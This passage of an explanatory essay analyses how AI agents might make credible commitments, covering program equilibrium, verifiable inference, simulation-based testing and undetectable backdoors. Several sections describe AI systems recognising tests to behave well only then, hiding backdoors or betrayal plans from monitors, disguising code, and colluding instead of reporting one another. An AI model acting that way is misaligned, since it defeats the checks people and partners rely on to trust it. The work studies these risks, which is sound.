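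Other methods don't need a shared seed. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the network's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could get around any such fingerprint by writing the text some other way, running the network over it afterwards and sending fingerprints that match perfectly. The match would show that the network had processed the text, but not that it had generated it. B's promise is about who makes the decisions, so A would need the shared seed.

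Checking only a sample of replies will usually catch a provider that cheats constantly but miss a single betrayal. Suppose B sends 100 replies and A recomputes each with a probability of 5 per cent. If another network wrote all of them, A has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of checking at least one. If another network wrote only the reply that breaks the promise, A has a 5 per cent chance of checking it. A should therefore check every message it intends to rely on.

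Even then, one wrong word may look like a rounding error, because a single token usually carries too little information to reliably tell the two apart. But this would help B's operator only where the network gave the wrong word and the right one nearly equal probability.

The larger drawback is that A needs B's weights, the seed and all of the network's inputs. If B will not share these with A, an auditor they both trust could do the check instead.

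### What a proof of identity leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof that an agent is safe. In their tests, one of the guardrails missed 46 per cent of the unsafe material. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that verifiers can check the measurement, and a dishonest developer can search that code for weaknesses. A financial news agent could therefore give misleading advice along with a valid proof that its guardrail had run.

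Likewise, B's principal can search B's network for situations in which B breaks its promises, and then bring one about. A can run its own tests, even on a secret network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a developer publishes a fingerprint of the network's weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adapt the network to the test. The developer then proves how the network scored without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues had implemented took 131 seconds.

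Such a proof covers only the inputs that the auditor chose. If a network betrays its partner in one situation in a thousand, 500 random tests have a 61 per cent chance of missing it. If it betrays only when the stakes are higher than in any test, more tests of the same kind will never reveal the betrayal. A would have to predict the network's behaviour another way, such as by studying its weights.

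B's principal also controls much of what the network reads, and could show it a forged message in which A releases B from its promise. Even a network that would otherwise keep the promise would then withhold the data, and every proof would be valid. Song's system does not check whether information from outside tools is true. Solberg requires the verifier to see the whole input, including any hidden instructions, so A could at least notice the forgery afterwards.

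No proof of this kind shows that B's principal is running only one system. Song says that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did what. An attestation covers one protected environment, but the machine next to it could be running anything. A can partly address this problem by ignoring every message that comes without a proof. That works if the other system would have to go through A to do any harm, for example by signing a contract. But if B has promised not to attack A's computers, a second system could still attack them without sending A any message.

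A proof also can't show what B's principal arranged beforehand. One example is Leskelä's case of a program that a system released a week earlier. The principal might also have already sold the data that B is now promising to share only with A. B could make that promise sincerely if it had no information about the sale.

A proof shows which network produced the message that A received on Monday, but not which network will be running on Friday, when the data is due. If the principal replaces the network on Thursday, A may notice on Friday that the proof is missing, but it will already have invested. A therefore needs something else to prevent or punish the replacement, such as hardware that enforces rules or a contract with a penalty.

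Proof of identity still has value despite these gaps. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's principal will get round the proof in one of these ways and betray A. The chance that B keeps its promise is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is high enough for A to invest. A should invest as long as it puts the chance of such a trick below about 47 per cent. But if a betrayal would be so damaging that A had to be 99 per cent sure, even a perfect proof of identity would not be enough, because A thinks the network itself keeps only 95 per cent of its promises.

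## Agents that read each other's code

Even with a perfect proof of identity, A was unsure whether B's network would keep its promise. A would not have this doubt if it could read B's program and work out what the program would do. Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's programs. It offers the strongest theoretical case that AI systems could make credible commitments to one another, because under its assumptions two players can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without a court, a deposit or future dealings.

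### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the central idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

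A program can therefore make the kind of conditional commitment that overcomes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A submits a program that defects, B's program can read this in the code and defect too.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) that, in two-player games with such conditional commitments, any payoffs the players could produce together can be an equilibrium. The only condition is that each player gets at least what it could get if the other did its worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player who defects never gets less. Game theorists had long known similar "folk theorems" for games that the same players repeat indefinitely, but with conditional commitments one round is enough.

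The theorem covers unequal agreements as well as equal ones. Suppose A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B's always cooperates. Each program does this only if the other player has submitted exactly the expected program, and otherwise defects. A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B can't gain by submitting a different program, because A's program would then defect and B would get at most 1.

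### A program that recognises its copies

The simplest program that sustains cooperation is CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot can compare the other program's code with its own without analyzing what that code does, but it is brittle. A player who added a blank line to the code would lose the other's cooperation, even though the program would behave exactly as before. Developers working independently would be unlikely to write identical programs, so they would need to agree on the exact code beforehand.

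### A program that looks for a proof

Bárász and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot can search for a proof forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version with a limited search, which they called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and later work calls DupocBot. DupocBot searches every proof of up to *k* symbols and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

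DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. If its proof system proves only true statements, the other program will then cooperate, so no opponent can exploit DupocBot. The outcome is harder to predict when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, so one might expect both to defect.

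In fact both cooperate, if *k* is large enough. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". The argument has three steps:

1. If P has a proof of at most *k* symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can establish this conditional statement by following the code.
2. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
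3. The system can therefore prove P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the proof fits within *k* symbols once *k* is large enough. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a non-circular proof, even though the theorem looks circular. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together, these two results give a proof of P, so P is true by step 1. So if L has a proof, P is true, which is what L means. This argument therefore proves L, and since L now has a proof, P follows.

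CupodBot, a program that looks more generous, does worse. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two CupodBots can each prove that the other will defect, so both do. Critch and colleagues note that many readers wrongly expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot.

### A program that simulates its opponent

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action.

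If two programs always simulated each other, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and neither would ever finish. The random element prevents this because some program in the chain eventually cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate and each gets 2.

Suppose B submits a program that always defects. With probability ε, A's simulating program cooperates anyway and B gets 3. Otherwise A's program foresees the defection and defects too, and B gets 1. B's average payoff is:

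3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is at most 2 if ε is at most 1/2. B could also submit a program that cooperates with probability *q*. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and B gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* on average. When ε is below 1/2, this rises with *q* and reaches 2 when *q* is 1, so B does best by cooperating every time.

Against a constant defector, A's program gets 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 it would get by defecting. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which contains 1/ε program runs on average. With ε at 0.05, A's program gets 0.95 against a defector, the defector gets 1.1, and two simulating programs need about 20 runs to reach a decision.

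The table compares the three programs.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | DupocBot, with a large enough *k* | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same program written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε |

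### Which commitment the players make

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by submitting something else, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The unequal split of 2.4 and 1.2 is also an equilibrium, whichever player gets the 2.4. If A submits a program that accepts only the split that favours A, and B submits one that accepts only equal cooperation, both programs defect and each player gets 1. The choice of programs is therefore similar to a game of chicken.

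In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined which equilibrium a population might settle on. They used eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The game had three groups of equilibria: one in which everyone cooperated, one in which everyone defected, and one in which both players cooperated in 61 per cent of encounters.

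Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs met at random and became more common when they earned more than average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.

Mutual defection was an equilibrium, but no population settled on it in the main simulation, which is encouraging. The simulation provides no evidence about unequal agreements, because each of the eight programs always gave the same response to a given opponent, and none could propose a split such as 2.4 and 1.2. Two powerful AI systems choosing their programs once would also lack a long selection process to guide them.

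### Checking the proofs by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues translated theirs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers can rely on the results without trusting the agents, as long as they check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

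The work confirmed that DupocBot cooperates with itself and proved a conjecture by Critch and colleagues that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The proof uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two must always take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

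The work also exposed a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect", and had said it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In fact, the program defects against everyone. If the statement has a proof, the program defects, so "I cooperate" is false, and in logic a conditional statement with a false first part counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this means that it has a proof. Three experts misjudged a program only a few lines long, so A has reason to be careful when it interprets B's code.

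Duclaux and colleagues considered all 78 pairings of 12 programs and worked out the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In one of them, DupocBot plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. This program does cooperate with DupocBot. But to prove that it will, DupocBot must show, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols will fail, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If none does, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

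### What happens as transparency falls

In most real cases, A would know something about B's program but could not read all of it. For example, A might be able to send B questions, or might know only which company trained B. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code.

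Each program also has a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. DupocBot can now be exploited, because a defector may look like a cooperator.

They measured transparency as the share of a program's initial uncertainty about its opponent that the information removes:

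transparency = 1 − (uncertainty that remains ÷ uncertainty at the start)

When an agent could be facing any of eight equally likely opponents, a transparency of 0.48 leaves it about as uncertain as if there were three. Duclaux and colleagues tried two kinds of information. Programs that act alike are hard to distinguish using behavioural information, and programs with similar code are hard to distinguish using information about the code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

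| Caution level | Behavioural information | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation dropped sharply as transparency fell below a threshold. At a caution level of 0.8, with behavioural information, every simulated population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.48, and every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47. Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges they cycled without settling, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

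The exact thresholds mean little outside this model. They depend on the eight programs and on every program in a simulation having the same caution level, so that none could protect itself by being more careful than the rest. The finding that there is only one threshold also depends on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperation also appeared in some ranges of low transparency and disappeared in between.

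Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result that does not depend on these choices. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action, the programs can sustain only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Information about B's program therefore helps A only if B cannot change its action without changing what A sees. A could know who developed B, how large B is and most of B's code, and still have no reason to cooperate.

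The same applies to testing, which constrains B only if B cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

Duclaux and colleagues have reason both to want cooperation between agents and to worry about it. Some safety methods have AI agents check one another's work, and two agents that should report each other's misconduct may both prefer to keep quiet. Cooperating in this way would be collusion, and the people in charge would want the agents to know less about each other.

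### Language models as readers of code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. The researchers took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They repeated the test after removing comments and disguising the names of the programs' main components, and again after replacing nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The next table gives some of the results. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reason before they answer by default, and the researchers told the other three models to reason step by step.

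| Model | Original code | Main names disguised | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The strongest models were evidently following the logic of the code, since scrambling the names lowered their scores by only a few points. They did worse on programs that act partly at random. In the investment example, a policy-selecting B would keep its promise if A's predictions were right more than 62.5 per cent of the time, and all five models were above that. But nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, and B's principal might write B's code to do so.

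Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. In each of ten stages, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote a Python program each, and the two programs played ten rounds against each other. A program could read its opponent's current code while it played, and an agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it helped. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

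The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Both they and the plain score-maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a changing population, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

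These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they appear. The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without the players seeing each other's code. The experiment therefore does not show that reading code would have led these agents to cooperate in a single round.

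An agent that reads another's code may face attempts to disguise what the code does. In the Coin Game, one agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and pick the best reply. It proposed to hide this with bland function names, a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule, and an unused decoy function. The finished program left out the comment and the decoy, but it still predicted the opponent's move, using a function with an innocuous name. A careful reader could still have worked out what the program did, because everything that determined its moves was in the code.

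In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried to make CliqueBot less brittle. They asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to independently write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, not only identical ones. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

This suggests that two developers need not agree on the exact text of a program in advance. But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when unsure, so it is unclear how much comparing code contributed. The programs also never faced an opponent that tried to exploit them. Some of the suggested methods, such as counting how often the word "cooperate" appears in the other program, would be easy to fool.

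### What the theory assumes

A program game builds a commitment device into its rules, because once the players submit their programs, the programs act and nobody can intervene. The theory shows what players could agree on with such a device, but B still has to get one. The theory depends mainly on three assumptions.

One is that the program that A reads is the program that acts. Attestation and proofs of inference can support this, though with the gaps already described.

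Another condition is that B cannot change the program after A has read it. If B can, the theorem about undetectable changes applies, and even DupocBot would not protect A, because its proof would be about a program that was no longer running. Large neural networks do not meet this condition unless something outside them enforces it. A ten-line program on an ordinary server does not meet it either, because its owner can edit the file.

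The remaining assumption is that A can work out what B's program will do. No method can do this for every possible program, but this limit matters less because B wants A to understand its program and can choose one that is easy to analyse.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why one network cannot usefully take another's weights as its input. A modern network may have billions of weights. If agent A's network grew large enough to read agent B's, B's would have to grow to read A's, and so on. Weights also describe behaviour poorly, because rearranging a network's units along with their connections produces a very different list of numbers without changing how the network behaves.

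Of the three programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, CliqueBot has the method that is easiest to adapt to neural networks, because two systems can compare hashes of their weights without understanding the weights. But two agents with the same weights may have different instructions and memories, and will if they work for different principals. The comparison would have to cover everything that affects the agents' decisions, and few pairs would pass.

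DupocBot's method does not currently work for large networks. Duclaux and colleagues consider the search for proofs too slow to be practical even for programs a few lines long. They determined what DupocBot would do by proving theorems about it. They also showed that DupocBot cooperates with itself if *k* is large enough, but did not calculate how large *k* must be. People who want to predict what a large network will do have to rely on weaker evidence than a proof, such as the patterns of activity inside it.

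Simulation is more practical, because A can run a network that it doesn't understand. A would need B's weights and all of B's inputs, including A's own program. If the simulation differed at all from the real interaction, B's network might detect the difference and behave differently.

### A small program that acts for a large network

B could write a short program to act for it and avoid being read itself. In the investment example, the program might contain a single rule, which is to send the data if A invests and withhold it otherwise. A would then get 10 if it invested and 4 if it didn't, so it would invest, and B would also get 10. A would not need to know anything about the network that wrote the rule.

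Lin and colleagues tested part of this idea by having the language model o4-mini write a program for each of two players, read the other player's program, and revise its own in response to the results. In three simple games in which both players had to choose matching actions, the programs quickly found the best combination. In a harder game, in which two players had to collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable and got worse towards the end. Some of the programs also failed to run. The players had the same interests in all of these games, so neither had any reason to break a promise. The experiment shows that language models can adapt short programs to each other, but not that they can use such programs to make commitments.

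A short program works best for promises with conditions a computer can check and actions it can carry out, such as releasing a payment when a file arrives. It could send A a file on time, but it couldn't check whether the file contained the data B had promised. A promise not to undermine A's business would be even harder to write as a short program, because a few lines of code can't list every way to break it. If B uses its network to decide such questions, A again has to predict what the network will do.

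The program also binds B only if B cannot bypass it. In the experiments with language models, under the rules of the game, a player could affect the outcome only through the program it had submitted. Outside such a game, B's network could delete the data before the program sends it, or sell a copy to A's competitor. B would have to give the program sole control of the data, and A would need evidence that B had done so.

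## Predicting what an opaque neural network will do

When a promise is too open-ended for a short program, A must predict how B's whole network will behave, even though A can see the network's weights but not understand them.

Leskelä doubts that A could do this. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would rest on elegant principles, so similarly intelligent agents could easily understand each other. Progress has instead come mostly from training ever larger networks, and she thinks the results may be as messy and opaque as human brains. AI systems may also differ from one another more than people do. Independently trained systems may lack an equivalent of the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to living in groups, so people could even be better than AI systems at showing honesty.

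This second argument is weaker for today's language models, because most of them learn from similar collections of human writing. Even so, in the experiments on announcements, models from different developers deviated from what they had announced in quite different games.

### The worm with 302 neurons

Leskelä argues that even a much more intelligent observer might struggle to predict what an opaque neural network will do. Nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next action. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and after years of effort researchers still mostly don't understand it.

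A commenter on her post questioned this example. Biologists know which of the worm's neurons connect to which (its architecture), but not how strongly each neuron affects the others (its weights). Nobody could run an artificial network from its architecture alone either. But if A has B's weights, A can run B's network and see what it does.

Research on the worm supports the reader. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), researchers have mapped the worm's wiring about ten times, but the maps do not give the strengths of the connections, so modellers must estimate them. One model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the neurons and adjusts their connections until the simulated activity resembles recordings from real worms. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) also uses brain recordings to fit the strength of each connection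 and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. When researchers measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also communicate outside their direct connections.

Another approach learns to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without using the wiring. With data from 284 worms, it can predict about 20 seconds ahead. The report estimates that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

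The worm example shows that a nearly complete diagram of a system's parts can be little help in predicting what the system will do. It does not rule out A predicting B, because A can copy every weight in B's network exactly and so is in a much better position than these biologists.

### What A learns by running B's network

Another reader suggested that two networks could use this method by exchanging their code. Each would then run the other in invented scenarios, including some in which the network being tested would gain from betrayal.

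In an ordinary deal, A should invest if B is more likely than not to keep its promise. If the scenarios are a fair sample of real situations, A needs only a few of them to check this, because a network that betrayed at least half the time would have at most a 3 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row (0.5^5). To rule out a betrayal rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence, A would need about 300 tests without a betrayal. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 it would need about 30,000, which an AI system could run.

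Making the sample fair is harder, because B's network might recognise a test and behave well only during the test. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* rules this out by assuming that the simulated AI either cannot tell that it is in a simulation or cannot react to being in one.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B's network always keeps its promises, and a 60 per cent chance that it betrays A whenever it fails to recognise a test. The table shows A's confidence that the network always keeps its promises after a series of tests with no betrayal.

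| Chance that a dishonest network recognises each test | After 10 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 66% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 42% | 65% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

These figures hold only if the network recognises each test independently of the others. If all the tests have the same telltale flaw, running 100 of them is little better than running one.

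Some differences between a test and reality are hard to remove. A can invent emails for a test, but it cannot forge a bank's digital signature on a receipt for its investment. A network that waited for a signed receipt before betraying A would pass every test that lacked one. A could obtain a real receipt by investing a small sum, but the network might wait for a larger sum before betraying A.

Being able to predict B can also leave A worse off. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives this example, with A's payoff first.

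| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for B whatever A does, so A expects left and chooses down, which gives A 2 and B 1. If B knows that A will simulate it before choosing, B can settle on right. A's best reply is then up, which gives A 1 and B 2. A's simulation of B therefore allows B to commit itself. The paper also describes games in which simulation harms both players because their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. B might refuse to share its weights if A could also use them to discover the lowest price B would accept.

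### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

B's principal might deliberately hide a betrayal in the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical inspection would find it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering the input. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company could then sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval, such as requesting a few dollars more or less.

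They proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes the inspector can run the network but not look inside it. The trainer adds a mechanism that checks each input for a digital signature hidden in the input's small details. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and without one the network behaves normally. An inspector who can't break the signature scheme has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. If B's principal hid such a mechanism in B's network, A could run the network for years without seeing a betrayal.

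The second result covers an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the method's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the altered network from one trained honestly, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network, one of which has a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to a restricted class of deep networks, in which even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector detect tampering.

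These two results mean that a clean inspection cannot by itself prove that B's network has no backdoor. They don't imply that any particular network contains one, and nobody has proved the second result for the large language models in use today.

### Three responses to the theorem

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question. Instead of deciding whether a network has a backdoor, the defender must decide whether the input it has just received is a trigger, meaning an input that sets the backdoor off. They set this up as a game:

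1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, but its answers to nearly all other inputs stay the same.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which it has.

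A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the alterations are rare enough. It collects random examples of the function's answers, uses them to predict the answer to the current input, and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 100, the best method needs 999 examples to reduce its error rate to 10 per cent. If the attacker altered one answer in 100,000, the chance that any of those examples is altered is only about 1 per cent.

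This defender is best at spotting rare betrayals as they happen, and those are the hardest to find by testing. Unfortunately for A, large networks have enormous VC dimensions. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed against every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. The defence works only because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas B's principal could choose it deliberately.

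A second response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. The *u*s cancel, so the answer should be *x* + *y*. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with different values of *u*, the most common result will be wrong at most about 1 per cent of the time.

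The method works because the answer to one addition can be worked out from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The question of whether B should keep its promise to A has no such structure, because A cannot work out the answer from B's replies to random questions about other promises.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers some reassurance about attackers who can work only through the labels in the training data. Such an attacker labels some examples as triggers and relies on ordinary training to teach the network the rule that distinguishes them. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for training to learn, and an inspector with as many labelled examples can learn any planted rule the same way the network did. In tests on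 four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and was impossible to reconstruct.

But if B's principal controls the training, it can tamper with the random numbers or write to the weights directly, as well as change the labels. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a rule rather than detecting that one exists. A would need many inputs that it already knew would make B betray it. It might get those after an incident, but by then it would have invested.

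### Reading a network's intentions

A could study how B's network reaches its decisions instead of waiting for the right input. Leskelä distinguishes building a network to be understandable from analysing it after training. Some researchers argue that any task probably has many equally good models, so at least one should be easy to understand. Leskelä doubts this holds for general intelligence, especially when developers are competing to build the most capable system.

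Dividing a network into modules might help, because A could examine each one on its own. But Leskelä worries that a dishonest system can make use of a trustworthy part. For example, B might have a reliable module for sending files and another that chooses the wrong file. More generally, she thinks that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not mean one can verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. One of her readers was more optimistic and thought it might be easier for one advanced network to scrutinise another than for the other to hide its intentions.

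Many current models also write out their reasoning, which A could read without examining B's weights. When the agents in *When Agents Lie* broke an announcement, they had privately planned to do so about 79 per cent of the time. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to keep or break its promise, and that reading B's plans would expose 79 per cent of betrayals with no false alarms. Seeing a harmless plan would then raise A's estimate of the chance that B keeps its promise from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21), or about 0.83.

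That estimate is probably too favourable to A. The agents in the experiment had no reason to hide their plans, whereas B's principal could train B to write harmless-looking ones. A model's reasoning may also leave out the broken promise, as it often did in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, so a monitor looking for an intention to deceive would find nothing. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about a system when its developer wants others to understand it, and weak evidence otherwise.

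### An arbitrator with more computing power

If A cannot assess B's network, a more capable system might be able to. Leskelä proposes an arbitrator, a third system that checks whether an agent's commitment is sincere but does not punish breaches. Agents that would never agree on a common set of laws might still accept an arbitrator, because no agent would have to use it. The arbitrator could also protect B's secrets by running B's network in private and telling A only whether B was likely to keep its promise.

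Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would still find large networks hard to interpret, and would have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history and on small inconsistencies in behaviour that the agent had failed to hide.

Leskelä suggests three ways in which an arbitrator might come about. AI companies or safety organisations could build one, AI systems could build one together, or a single agent that others already trusted could take on the role in return for resources or security. The last option creates a conflict of interest. She thinks that if several agents with similar abilities built the arbitrator together, they could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it.

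The theorems about backdoors make that confidence harder to justify, because a builder who controlled the random numbers used in training might be able to plant a bias that the others could not detect. As a remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose that several parties generate the random numbers jointly. For example, A and B could each choose a digit, combine it with enough random data to prevent guessing, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the combination. They then reveal the digits, add them and keep the last digit of the sum. If A chose 7 and B chose 5, the result is 2. Neither can change its digit after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one chose randomly.

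This would block the constructions that tamper only with random numbers, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues. The builders would also have to agree on the training data and prove that they had followed the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. They also consider the problem much harder when one party contributes expertise as well as computing power, because there is no standard method to check against.

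The arbitrator must also be worth its cost. In the investment example, proof of B's good faith was worth at most 12 to A and B together. If each check cost 2 and the arbitrator had fixed costs of 1.2 million a year, it would need at least 120,000 such deals a year to pay for itself. Leskelä adds that the arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it assesses. But she suggests that agents may need it only during an unstable early period, after which the most valuable commitments will be in place. That seems plausible for one-off agreements, but less so for a promise of lasting restraint from an agent that can rewrite itself, because the arbitrator would have to check the agent again after every rewrite.

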